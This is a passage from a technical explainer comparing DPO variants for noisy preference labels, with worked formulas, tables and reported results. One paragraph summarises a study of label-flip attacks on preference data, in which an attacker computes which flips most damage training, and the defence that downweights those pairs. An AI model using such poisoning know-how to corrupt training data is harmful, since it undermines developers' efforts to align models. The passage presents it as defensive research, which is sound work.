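With p = 0.75 and ε = 0.1, this is 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70. Flips pull every probability towards 0.5, and inverting the formula undoes the pull:

p = (recorded share − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

For a recorded share of 0.7, the result depends heavily on the assumed flip rate.

| Assumed flip rate ε | True preference p | Target h at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 8.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 11 |
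| 0.2 | 0.83 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 1 | infinite |

The same ten votes fit every row, so the developer has to estimate ε separately, for example by mixing in pairs where one answer is plainly wrong and counting how often annotators choose it. Christiano and colleagues assume that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, which amounts to a flip rate of 5% because half of the random answers are right by chance.

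The inversion can also give impossible probabilities. At ε = 0.1, a vote of ten to nothing for y₁ becomes 1.125. When everyone prefers y₁, this happens 35% of the time. With one vote per pair, the result is always either 1.125 or −0.125.

### Robust DPO

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derived a loss that in effect trains on these impossible labels. They wanted a loss that uses only the recorded label but equals, on average over the possible flips, the DPO loss on the true one. Let m be the margin in favour of the recorded winner, so that L(recorded) = −log σ(m) and L(reversed) = −log σ(−m). Robust DPO minimises

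[(1 − ε) L(recorded) − ε L(reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

To check the average, call the DPO loss on the true label A and the loss on its reverse B. The record is right with probability 1 − ε, and the robust loss is then [(1 − ε)A − εB]/(1 − 2ε). With probability ε the record is reversed, and A and B change places. The average is

[(1 − ε)²A − ε(1 − ε)B + ε(1 − ε)B − ε²A] / (1 − 2ε)

The B terms cancel. What remains is A, because (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε.

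For example, suppose y₁ is the true winner, the policy's margin for it is 2 and ε = 0.1. The DPO loss on the true label is 0.127. The robust loss is −0.123 if the recorded label is correct and 2.377 if it is reversed. Its expected value is 0.9 × (−0.123) + 0.1 × 2.377 = 0.127, which matches the DPO loss on the true label.

### Robust and conservative DPO pull in opposite directions

Conservative DPO can use the same ε, by giving every recorded winner a label of 1 − ε. Since L(reversed) − L(recorded) = m, both losses reduce to the DPO loss plus a term in the margin:

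conservative: −log σ(m) + εm

robust: −log σ(m) − [ε/(1 − 2ε)]m

Conservative DPO penalises the margin, which gives a gradient weight of 1 − q − ε. Robust DPO rewards the margin, and its gradient weight is 1 − q + ε/(1 − 2ε). At ε = 0.1, the weights are 0.9 − q for conservative DPO and 1.125 − q for robust DPO.

| Margin for the recorded winner | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
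| −2 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 1.01 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.007 | −0.09 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | −0.10 | 0.125 |

At the start of training, when every margin is zero, the three losses differ only in the size of their steps. Conservative DPO multiplies DPO's weight of 0.5 by 1 − 2ε, and robust DPO divides it by the same factor. At ε = 0.4, the weights are 0.1 for conservative DPO, 0.5 for DPO and 2.5 for robust DPO.

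With many votes on a pair, the three methods also converge to different probabilities. If p = 0.75 and ε = 0.1, DPO converges to the recorded share of 0.70 and robust DPO to 0.75. Conservative DPO converges to 0.66 because it smooths votes that the flips have already moved toward 0.5.

Conservative DPO is justified under a different assumption. It treats ε as doubt about a single record. If every pair has one true winner, and the developer knows nothing else about the pair, the recorded winner is the true one with probability 1 − ε, and conservative DPO uses that probability as the label. Robust DPO treats ε as a property of the whole dataset. Because flips have made preferences look weaker than they are, it exaggerates the preference in every record, right or wrong, and relies on the correct records to outweigh the incorrect ones.

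The names "robust DPO" and "conservative DPO" are easy to mix up. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* prints the robust loss with a plus sign between its two terms, which makes it conservative DPO. A developer can check an implementation by computing the loss on a pair with a large margin. For robust DPO, the loss should be negative.

### When a wrong label has nothing to outvote it

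Suppose ten pairs are so alike that the policy gives the better answer the same margin in all of them, and the dataset records nine correctly and one wrongly. At ε = 0.1, robust DPO's average weight towards the better answer is

0.9 × (1 − q + 0.125) − 0.1 × (q + 0.125) = 1 − q

where q is the predicted preference for the better answer. This is DPO's weight on clean labels, so the correction works perfectly.

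A large model, however, can distinguish the ten pairs and fit the wrong record separately. The robust loss on that record keeps falling as the policy's margin in favour of the wrong answer grows. It is −0.62 at a margin of 5, −1.25 at 10 and −12.5 at 100. DPO has no finite target on a single hard label either, but its gradient weight fades towards zero as the margin grows. Robust DPO's weight never drops below ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.125 at ε = 0.1. At a margin of 5, its weight is about 20 times DPO's. At ε = 0.4 the minimum weight is 2, four times DPO's starting weight.

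Liu (2021) analysed the same kind of correction in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, for classifiers that can memorise their training data. If an example, or a group of close variants, appears many times, the correction very probably works better than memorising the noisy labels. For rare examples, it has a substantial chance of doing worse. Most preference pairs are rare in this sense.

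Some smoothing is often useful even on clean data, and this affects which correction is better. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, derived the best label for a recorded winner when flips are random. If a label of 1 − s works best on clean data, the best label on noisy data is

(1 − s − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

This is the inversion formula again, applied to the average label the developer wants for the pair. With s = 0.1, the best label is 0.94 at a flip rate of 5%, exactly 1 at 10% and 1.5 at 30%. Flips already provide some smoothing, so the developer should add less as flips become more common, and eventually use a label above 1. In Wei and colleagues' classification experiments, ordinary smoothing did best at low noise rates and labels above 1 did best at high ones. They also found that it helps to start with the ordinary loss and switch later, because networks learn the clean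 examples first.

Another way to use a known flip rate is to put the flips into the prediction instead of the label. The loss is then

−log[(1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q)]

which is how Christiano and colleagues handled random answers. Chowdhury and colleagues start from this loss and reject it because its average is not the DPO loss on true labels. But with many votes its minimum is still at the true preference, since the expression in brackets has to match the recorded share. On a single label it can fall no lower than −log(1 − ε), or 0.105 at ε = 0.1, and its weight fades to zero. The weight is also small when the policy strongly disagrees with the record. At a margin of −5 it is 0.05, compared with 0.99 for DPO and 1.12 for robust DPO. A policy that has learned the general pattern can therefore largely ignore a label that contradicts it, although a policy that is confidently wrong will also be slow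 to learn. Chowdhury and colleagues' experiments don't include this loss, which seems the more natural choice for a model that can memorise.

A developer who doesn't know ε can use a symmetric loss, as *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proposes. A loss is symmetric if its values for the two possible labels always add up to the same constant. The simplest example is 1 − q. Random flips multiply such a loss by 1 − 2ε and add a constant, so they don't move its minimum. But the minimum doesn't reflect how strong a preference is. If 70% of people prefer y₁, the loss is lowest when q = 1, just as it would be if everyone did.

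### What the guarantee covers

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the trained policy approaches the best one as the dataset grows. For a policy with fixed internal features, and enough variety in the data, the shortfall in average reward is at most a constant times

√κ / (γβ(1 − 2ε)) × √(d/n)

Here n is the number of pairs, d is the number of parameters, and γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the margins that the policy can reach. The value of κ is smaller when the starting model's answers cover more of what a policy might write.

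The proof assumes a limit on the size of the parameters, and so on the margins, which keeps the loss from falling without limit. Raising the largest permitted margin from 5 to 10 makes γ about 146 times smaller and weakens the bound by the same factor. For a neural network whose internal features also change during training, the bound contains an extra term that doesn't shrink however much data the developer collects. Even without that term, √(d/n) is more than 800 for a model with 7 billion trainable parameters and 10,000 pairs. The theorem shows that the correction is sound when there are more pairs than parameters and what the model learns from one pair applies to others, but it doesn't rule out memorisation in a language model whose parameters are all trained.

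To reach the same theoretical bound as DPO with clean labels, robust DPO needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs, where ε is the flip rate. That is about 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 at 20%, 6.3 at 30% and 25 at 40%.

At ε = 0.4, flips turn a true preference of 0.75 into a recorded one of 0.55, which is only a fifth as far from an even split. Measuring a distance five times smaller with the same relative precision takes 25 times as many votes. The correction multiplies the distance by five to restore it, but it also multiplies the random error by five. Reducing the flip rate from 40% to 30% would improve precision as much as quadrupling the dataset.

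### Tests with random flips

Chowdhury and colleagues tested robust DPO by training GPT2-large, a small model, to write positive film reviews. The model wrote four continuations of each opening, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, from 0 to 1. They kept only pairs of continuations whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, reversed each label with probability 0.4, and trained on 10,000 pairs.

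| Training steps | DPO, clean labels | DPO | Conservative DPO | IPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| 400 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.99 |

Robust DPO matched training on clean labels. The corrected loss also helped when training used a separate reward model and reinforcement learning, raising the average reward from 0.78 to 0.94. The conservative loss came second in that setting, at 0.87, although with DPO it had done worse than no correction.

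The conditions suited the method almost perfectly. The flips were random, the developer knew their rate, and every true preference was clear. The true preferences also all followed the same rule, that positive reviews are better, so the 60% of labels that were correct could outweigh the rest. A run of 1,000 steps with 16 pairs each is only 1.6 passes over the data, which leaves little time to memorise individual labels. Some of the gap may also come from the size of the updates, because with the same β, robust DPO's first update is 25 times as large as conservative DPO's unless the optimiser rescales it.

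The second test used Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, which has an unknown flip rate. Chowdhury and colleagues tried values of ε from 0.1 to 0.4 for robust DPO and chose 0.1, which predicted held-out labels best. The table shows how much each loss raised the win rate against the dataset's preferred answers, compared with the model before preference training.

| Model | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
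|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-large | 22.2% | 18.3% | 24.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 45.8% | 39.2% | 51.2% |

The order is the same for both models, and it matches how strongly each loss pushes the policy. Chowdhury and colleagues don't compare the policies at equal KL divergence, so a smaller β might have helped DPO and conservative DPO just as much. They also ran conservative DPO with the ε chosen for robust DPO.

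The best ε may differ from the flip rate. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites research that puts the noise in this dataset above 25%. Some of that noise is probably disagreement rather than error, but a developer who treated it all as flipped labels would set ε well above the value that worked.

### How much harm random flips do without a correction

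Im and Li ask whether ordinary losses need correcting at all. Their theory covers DPO, IPO and SLiC, a loss that stops increasing the margin once it reaches 1. The theory describes early training, before the loss has fallen far, when a model has had little chance to memorise.

In their simplified setting, each prompt is a point in the model's internal representation, and the preferred answer is a single token. The prompts form two clusters, each with a different preferred token. If the clusters are tight and far apart, the model ranks nearly all new pairs correctly until the flip rate ε comes close to one half, and how close depends on the number of training pairs. If the clusters are loose, the number of training pairs needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², the same factor as in Chowdhury and colleagues' bound.

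This makes sense because random flips weaken a preference without reversing it. As long as ε is below 0.5, an answer that most people prefer still wins most of the recorded comparisons. A policy that learns from the pairs together will rank the answers correctly, even though it underestimates how strong the preference is. The theorem concerns only ranking, so it doesn't show that the policy predicts the strength of preferences accurately.

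Im and Li tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with sets of statements about how an AI system might behave, reversing up to half of the labels. In the model's representation, the average of the statements about willingness to make acausal trades was a distance of 18.3 from the average of their opposites. For statements about a desire to remove safety precautions, the distance was only 5.1. Accuracy on the first set held up until a larger share of the labels was reversed, while accuracy on the second soon began to fall almost linearly towards 50%. The instruction-tuned version separated statements from their opposites better in both sets and was more robust to reversed labels. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B was worse in both respects.

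A developer can measure this distance before training, and Im and Li recommend a noise-aware loss when it is small. They didn't analyse such losses, so we don't yet know whether robust DPO would help when the distance is small. Their tasks are also much simpler than comparing two long answers, which may differ in many ways at once.

### When the errors are not random

Annotators' mistakes often have causes, such as a tendency to miss errors in confident prose, that affect some pairs much more than others. Suppose annotators reverse 80% of the labels on each pair in one group, which makes up an eighth of the dataset, and none elsewhere. The average flip rate is 10%, so the developer sets ε = 0.1. If everyone would prefer y₁ on a careful reading, a pair in that group has a true share of 1 but a recorded share of 0.2. The correction changes the recorded share to (0.2 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.125, which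 is further from the truth. The correction always moves a share away from 0.5, so it makes the share less accurate wherever reversed labels outnumber correct ones.

In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested the losses on flips of this kind, as baselines for a method that estimates a separate flip rate for each pair. They reversed a pair's label when a score based on its features, such as the lengths of its answers, exceeded a threshold. The table gives accuracy on clean held-out pairs from UltraFeedback and win rates against the starting model.

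| Model and share reversed | Accuracy: DPO | Accuracy: conservative | Accuracy: robust | Win rate: DPO | Win rate: conservative | Win rate: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 20% | 73.9% | 75.2% | 74.0% | 62.9% | 64.5% | 59.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 40% | 65.0% | 65.7% | 64.0% | 56.1% | 56.1% | 55.9% |
| Mistral-7B, 20% | 71.4% | 73.0% | 72.0% | 45.8% | 47.8% | 44.8% |
| Mistral-7B, 40% | 62.1% | 63.2% | 63.1% | 35.4% | 34.6% | 36.7% |

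Conservative DPO beat robust DPO in seven of the eight comparisons. Most of the gaps were small, but robust DPO showed no sign of the large advantage it had with random flips. Results on the much smaller Pythia-1B were mixed.

An attacker can deliberately break the assumption. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) show that, for policies with fixed features, each flip shifts the gradient by an amount that depends only on the pair, so one can calculate in advance which flips would do the most damage. Their defence removes or downweights those pairs.

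In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) studied a more realistic source of errors, a supervisor less capable than the model it trains. In one experiment, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and the larger Mistral-7B learned to imitate them through supervised fine-tuning, which uses example answers rather than comparisons. Mistral then wrote new solutions, a classifier built from the same Gemma model compared them, and Ye and colleagues trained Mistral on these comparisons for four rounds.

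DPO brought little or no improvement over supervised fine-tuning, in this experiment and in others on mathematics, database queries and following instructions. When the comparisons came from a judge that knew the correct answers, DPO did improve the model. The corrected losses didn't solve the problem:

| Loss | Accuracy after round 1 | Accuracy after round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 34.1% |
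| IPO | 36.0% | 34.6% |
| Conservative DPO | 35.9% | 35.3% |
| Robust DPO | 35.7% | 33.9% |

With about 3,000 test problems, each figure has a standard error of nearly a point, so the ranking is uncertain. But no loss produced a more accurate model after four rounds than after one, and robust DPO scored lowest. Ye and colleagues suggest that the errors were systematic. A small model that can't judge a step correctly will misjudge many solutions containing it, always in the same direction, so the errors add up instead of cancelling out.

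The faulty demonstrations probably contributed too. Unreliable comparisons required a large β, which kept the policy close to a starting model that had already learned the supervisor's mistakes. Ye and colleagues got better results by using the comparisons to replace bad demonstrations and then repeating the fine-tuning from the beginning, reaching 37.9% after four rounds.

Labels from people working under time pressure caused less trouble. Ye and colleagues gave annotators between 30 seconds and a minute to compare answers to everyday instructions, and DPO still improved the model, although the gains soon levelled off when β was small. They think such answers are fairly easy to compare even in a hurry. The assumption of random flips is probably most reasonable for tasks like these, where an annotator who paid attention would get the label right, and it is least reasonable where the annotator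 can't tell which answer is correct.

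## Estimating during training which labels to trust

A single flip rate treats every label as equally likely to be wrong, although some annotators are more careful than others and some pairs are easier to get wrong. Several methods instead estimate how far to trust each label while the policy trains. Most of them start from one hard label per pair, so they have no other votes to compare it with and rely mainly on the policy. If the policy has learned from thousands of other pairs that people prefer short answers to simple questions, a record in which the long account of the sky beat the short one looks like a mistake, although the annotator could equally have wanted the physics.

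### A flip rate for each annotator

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, give each annotator a separate flip rate ε and estimate it by expectation-maximisation. The Dawid-Skene model does the same, but it needs several votes on each pair. RE-PO can work with one, because the policy's prediction takes the place of the other votes. The expectation step calculates the probability that a record is correct:

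w = (1 − ε)q / [(1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q)]

where q is the predicted preference for the recorded winner. In the maximisation step, the policy trains on w as a soft label, with the same cross-entropy loss as conservative DPO. The annotator's new reliability, 1 − ε, is the average w across their records. In practice, RE-PO updates both after every small batch and moves the reliability only part of the way to its new value.

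With ε = 0.1, every record starts at w = 0.9, because the margin is zero before training. If training on other pairs pushes the margin for a recorded winner down to −2, w falls to 0.55, and at −5 it is 0.06.

For DPO with ε below one half, each record still trains the policy towards its own winner, because the gradient weight is w − q and w is always larger than q. The effect is very weak, with a weight of 0.05 at a margin of −5. Cao and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that the loss then trains the policy towards the other answer. The weight w − q is also the gradient weight of −log[(1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q)], the loss that Christiano and colleagues used for random answers. RE-PO's contribution is to learn ε and let it differ between annotators.

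Cao and colleagues prove that the estimated reliabilities converge to the true ones if the policy's predictions already match people's true preferences. This is a strong assumption, since training is supposed to produce such a policy. They report that RE-PO generally improved results with four losses, including DPO and IPO, on two models, by up to 7.0 points on AlpacaEval 2. RE-PO has done less well in tests by others.

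### Correct, reversed or tied

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) adds a third possibility, a tie, and can reverse a label. Suppose the long account of the sky is recorded as the winner, and the policy's margin for it is −0.4.

The method first standardises the margin, using running estimates of the mean and standard deviation of recent margins. If these are 0.1 and 0.5, the standardised margin is z = (−0.4 − 0.1)/0.5 = −1. It then scores the three possibilities. With the default settings, the scores are

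correct: log a + z/0.55

reversed: log b − z/0.55

tie: log c − |z|/1.15

where a, b and c are starting weights. Exponentiating the scores and dividing by their sum gives three weights that add up to 1. Cho and colleagues leave the starting weights out of their table of settings. If they are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, this record gets weights of 0.16 for correct, 0.78 for reversed and 0.05 for a tie.

Each possibility has its own loss. "Correct" uses the DPO loss, −log σ(m), and "reversed" uses −log σ(−m). The tie loss is log(1 + e^|m|), which equals the larger of the other two, so it pulls the margin towards zero from either side. Unlike the pull of the Rao-Kupper and Davidson tie losses, this pull doesn't fade to zero as the margin approaches zero. The corrected loss is the weighted average of the three. The method treats the weights as constants when computing the gradient, so the policy can't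 reduce its loss by changing them.

A confidence gate then decides how much of the corrected loss to use. The confidence is

[(largest weight − 1/3) / (2/3)]^0.8

which is 0 when the three weights are equal and 1 when one of them is 1. Here it is 0.73. Multiplying by the maximum strength, 0.85, gives 0.62, so the final loss is 62% corrected loss and 38% ordinary DPO. During a warm-up covering the first 7% of training, the method uses only DPO, and afterwards the strength rises to its maximum.

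The record's final loss is 0.48 times the loss for a win by the long answer, 0.48 times the loss for a win by the short one and 0.03 times the tie loss. This is close to a soft label of 0.5. The gradient weight towards the long answer is 0.11, compared with 0.60 in DPO. Even when PLC-DPO assigns probability 1 to a label being reversed, it keeps 15% of the ordinary DPO loss, which amounts to a soft label of 0.15 for the recorded winner. PLC-DPO is therefore similar to conservative DPO with a soft label that varies by pair and training step.

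Standardising the margins can make the method treat a correct label as reversed, even when the policy agrees with it. Suppose three labels are all correct and the policy agrees with all of them, with margins of 2, 5 and 8. The first has a z of −1.2, and with the starting weights above, the method would give it a weight of 0.88 for "reversed". The confidence gate reduces the effect of this error but doesn't remove it.

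### How PLC-DPO performed

Cho and colleagues tested PLC-DPO on 57 combinations of training data, starting model and benchmark. In each, a reward model compared PLC-DPO's answers with those of a DPO model trained on the same data. On average, PLC-DPO won 60.5% of comparisons against DPO, and the next-best method, rDPO, won 55.5%.

| Training data | Cells | PLC-DPO | rDPO | RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
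| UltraFeedback | 21 | 60.7% | 45.4% | 48.0% |
| HH-Golden | 15 | 74.3% | 78.9% | 50.4% |
| Nectar | 14 | 50.6% | 49.2% | 49.9% |
| ORPO-mix | 7 | 50.2% | 48.1% | 48.8% |
| All | 57 | 60.5% | 55.5% | 49.2% |

Other papers use "rDPO" for robust DPO, but this paper's list of baselines cites a length-penalising version of DPO under that name, so it is unclear which method came second. PLC-DPO did no better than plain DPO on Nectar and ORPO-mix, which Cho and colleagues consider relatively clean. The 57 cells come from only ten trained models per method, so they are weaker evidence than 57 independent results would be. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, one PLC-DPO model beat DPO on 57% of 200 AlpacaEval 2 prompts and 61% of the 80 prompts in another benchmark, Vicuna.

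Conservative DPO appears only in a separate comparison on UltraFeedback, with three models and seven benchmarks. It scored below 50% in 18 of the 21 model-benchmark pairs and averaged 46%. An excessive KL penalty doesn't easily explain this, because β was 0.01, which gives a label of 0.9 a target h of 220 and so left the policy a lot of room to move. The result may not hold in other set-ups, since *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2025) found that conservative DPO outperformed DPO in five of eight comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

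PLC-DPO's advantage was clearest on data with many random errors. When 30% of labels were reversed, its average win rate against DPO trained on the same data rose from 50.0% to 72.3% on Nectar and from 50.9% to 69.5% on ORPO-mix. On Vicuna, a small PLC-DPO model trained with 30% of labels reversed won 62% of the 80 comparisons against DPO trained on the original labels.

With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the full method averaged 59.0% across four benchmarks. It averaged 57.6% without the tie option, 51.6% without the reversed option, and 48.9% without the warm-up and gate.

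The weight on the tie option also barely changed with human disagreement. When Cho and colleagues ran a trained model on the individual annotations in MultiPref, the average tie weight was 0.081 on unanimous pairs, 0.090 on pairs where annotators disagreed and 0.100 on pairs where the most common verdict was a tie. With over 10,000 pairs, these differences are statistically clear but much too small to identify ambiguous pairs. Ties affected results more when Cho and colleagues added them to the training data. As the share of pairs with equal scores rose from 0% to 30%, PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO rose from 58.3% to 68.5%, and RE-PO's from 46.8% to 51.6%.

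### Predicting errors from the pair itself

RE-PO estimates a flip rate for each annotator, while Xu and colleagues' flipping-aware DPO estimates one for each pair. It uses the same loss, −log[(1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q)], but predicts ε with a logistic regression on six features, which are the average and the difference of the two answers' lengths, log-probabilities and implicit rewards under the policy. The features don't depend on which answer won, so the regression can learn that annotators often mislabel pairs of long answers, but not directly that they favour long answers.

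At the start of training, a pair's gradient weight is 0.5 − ε, where ε is its predicted flip rate. A pair with a predicted flip rate of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.4, one with 0.5 gets 0, and one with 0.8 gets −0.3, which trains the policy towards the recorded loser. After a warm-up for the regression, training alternates between the regression and the policy.

With 40% of the labels in UltraFeedback reversed, Llama-3.1-8B reached 78.9% accuracy on clean held-out pairs and a 68.5% win rate against the starting model. No other method exceeded 66.6% accuracy or a 56.1% win rate.

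The test strongly favoured the method, because the score that decided which labels to reverse came from a logistic model of the same kind of features that the regression used. The regression therefore had to recover only a single cut-off. Xu and colleagues restricted it to the length features to make the test more realistic, but in the example they plot, its predictions still had a correlation of 0.935 with the simulated flip probabilities, so the restriction did little harm to its predictions. On UltraFeedback's original labels, the method raised the accuracy of the much smaller Pythia-1B from 68.2% to 73.1%, but the win rate stayed at 67%.

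Better features can't solve another problem, which is that replacing ε with 1 − ε and q with 1 − q leaves the loss unchanged. If the shorter answer wins 80% of the comparisons between two long essays, people may prefer the shorter essay, with annotators erring 20% of the time, or the longer one, with annotators erring 80% of the time. Both explanations fit the data equally well, and only what the policy has learned from other pairs favours one of them. The paper's two theorems don't help, because one assumes that the flip probabilities are correct and the other assumes that the policy is.

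### Ignoring extreme contradictions

A loss can also limit the effect of bad labels without estimating which ones they are. DPO gives the most weight to records that the policy finds least plausible. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, reduce that weight by combining the DPO loss with the symmetric loss 1 − q. The gradient weight becomes

[4α / (1 + α)²] × (1 − q)(1 + αq)

where α, usually 14, sets how much the symmetric loss counts.

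Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, go further. They want a reversed label's influence to fall to zero as the policy's disagreement with it grows, a property that statisticians call redescending. Their loss, Hölder-DPO, has a setting γ. At the default value of 2, the loss for a pair is

−3q² + 2q³

and the gradient weight is 6q²(1 − q)². The table compares the weights, with ε = 0.1 for RE-PO.

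| Margin for the recorded winner | DPO | RE-PO | ROPO | Hölder-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1.00 | 0.0004 | 0.25 | 0.00000001 |
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.0003 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.02 | 0.0003 |

If the policy has learned that people prefer longer answers and gives a margin of −5 to a short answer that won, Hölder-DPO practically ignores the record, giving it a weight over 3,000 times smaller than DPO does. This is useful if the annotator clicked the wrong button. But if the long answer contains a subtle error that the annotator caught, the label is correct and the record is just the kind of example the policy needs. Hölder-DPO treats both cases the same way because its loss depends only on the margin.

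ROPO also discards the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. In one test on Reddit summaries, 60% of the discarded pairs had labels that Liang and colleagues had reversed. ROPO then generates new answers to each discarded pair's prompt and adds a pair in which one of the original two answers is preferred to a new one.

In Liang and colleagues' tests, ROPO's performance fell little when labels were wrong. Reversing 40% of labels lowered Mistral-7B's win rate on summaries from 79.0% to 75.8% with ROPO, and from 63.0% to 49.6% with DPO. Cho and colleagues found ROPO nearly as good as PLC-DPO on UltraFeedback (59.6%) and on the data with 30% reversed labels. On the unaltered Nectar and HH-Golden data, however, ROPO won only 34.6% and 39.0% of comparisons with DPO. They don't separate the effects of the loss, the discarding and the new answers, so we can't tell which of them caused these low win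 rates.

Dr. DPO (distributionally robust DPO) also gives less weight to implausible records. It replaces the average loss with −β′ log(average of q^(1/β′)), where β′ is a setting separate from β. Differentiating this formula gives each pair a weight of q^(1/β′)(1 − q), divided by the average of q^(1/β′). This weight falls to zero as q does if the other pairs have ordinary predictions, although Fujisawa and colleagues class the loss as not redescending. In Cho and colleagues' 57 cells, Dr. DPO averaged 50.3% against DPO, so it made little difference.

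These losses treat a minority's votes like errors. If 70% of people prefer y₁ and the dataset keeps every vote, DPO's target is q = 0.70 and ROPO's is 0.95. At γ = 2, the Hölder-DPO loss is symmetric, so it is lowest at q = 1. Liang and colleagues keep some of the DPO loss in ROPO partly because its milder predictions might avoid discrimination against minorities, but at α = 14 the DPO loss does little to prevent such discrimination.

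Hölder-DPO also estimates the share of wrong labels in a dataset. At γ = 2, the estimate is

1 − (average q × average q²) / (average q³)

If the policy gives q = 1 to 80% of the recorded winners and q = 0 to the rest, the formula correctly gives an error rate of 20%. The method then marks the 20% of records with the lowest q as mislabelled. The theory assumes that a good policy gives wrong labels, and only wrong labels, a probability near zero. This assumption fails in a dataset that has no mistakes but in which people split 70 to 30 on every pair. At the loss's optimum, q is 1 for the majority's votes and 0 for the others, so the formula gives an error rate of 30%.

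Fujisawa and colleagues estimate that about 25% of the labels in Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations are wrong. In many of the pairs they inspected, both answers gave information that a model should refuse to provide. Annotators could easily disagree about such pairs without making a mistake. Removing the pairs marked as mislabeled improved the win rates, as judged by GPT-4, for all the losses tested, but this would happen whether the labels were wrong or just uninformative.

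Hölder-DPO worked well when labels were flipped at random. On multilingual conversations with 40% of labels reversed, it won 63.1% and 64.7% of comparisons with two models, while DPO won 58.0% and 60.2%. It found reversed labels almost perfectly in HH-Golden, but GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers in that dataset, which makes reversed labels easy to spot. Its estimate of the error rate depends on γ. With 40% of labels reversed in a film-review task, the estimate was 24% at γ = 2, 41% at γ = 6 and 44% at γ = 8.

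### Doubt about the soft label itself

A developer who has soft labels still doesn't know them exactly. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, train on the worst case over a range of labels around p̂. Their method, DPO-PRO, allows any label within √(ρp̂(1 − p̂)) of p̂, where ρ sets the width of the range, and uses the one that gives the current policy the highest loss. When the policy favours y₁, that is the lowest label in the range, and when it favours y₂, the highest. Unless the range reaches 0 or 1, the result is the soft cross-entropy loss plus a penalty:

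√(ρp̂(1 − p̂)) × |m|

The penalty costs almost nothing to compute. Kim and colleagues use one value of ρ for all pairs, but with ρ = 1/M, where M is the number of votes, the width is exactly the standard error of the vote share. The method then reduces margins most where the votes say least:

| Votes for y₁ | Soft label | Lowest label in the range | Target m, soft cross-entropy | Target m, DPO-PRO |
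|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 1.10 | 0.13 |
| 7 of 10 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| 70 of 100 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.64 |

In the first row, the range includes 0.5, so the penalty holds the margin at zero, as if the pair were a tie. A unanimous vote has a range of zero width, however many people voted, so the loss becomes ordinary DPO, as it does with hard labels. Kim and colleagues suggest smoothing hard labels first, but this gives every pair the same range. DPO-PRO is then conservative DPO with more smoothing, as long as the policy agrees with the recorded label.

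They report that DPO-PRO was more robust to noise than other versions of DPO. They simulated noise by mixing each probability p with 1 − p, which moves every label towards 0.5. DPO-PRO moves the target further in the same direction, so its advantage can't come from recovering the original preferences.

Rashidinejad and Tian let the labels themselves move. They worry that a good answer may lose a rarely made comparison by chance, and that training on it will then spoil a model that was right to begin with. In their method, POWER-DL, each recorded winner starts with a label of 1. After every step, the label moves a fraction γ of the way towards the value at which the gradient would vanish. With one vote per pair, that value is the policy's own prediction:

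new label = (1 − γ) × old label + γq

The gradient weight is the label minus q, so the pair stops affecting the policy once the label equals q. Suppose the policy starts undecided and each step raises the margin m by a constant a times the gradient weight. The margin then stops rising at m = (a/γ)(1 − q). The prediction moves only from 0.50 to 0.51 if a/γ is 0.1, but reaches 0.84 if a/γ is 10.

In the theory, *a* is large for comparisons that occur often in the data and small for rare ones. Almost every pair in a language dataset is unique, so *a* depends instead on how quickly the policy learns from that pair and similar ones. A label that fits a common pattern will change the policy before the label fades, but an unusual one will fade before it can do so, even if it is correct.

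POWER-DL also changes the loss in other ways, so the effect of moving labels is best judged by comparing the method with and without them. Moving labels gave modest gains in all four set-ups with Llama-3-8B models, adding 2.0 to 3.6 points to the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate and 1.3 to 3.5 points to the Arena-Hard score.

### When the policy grades its own labels

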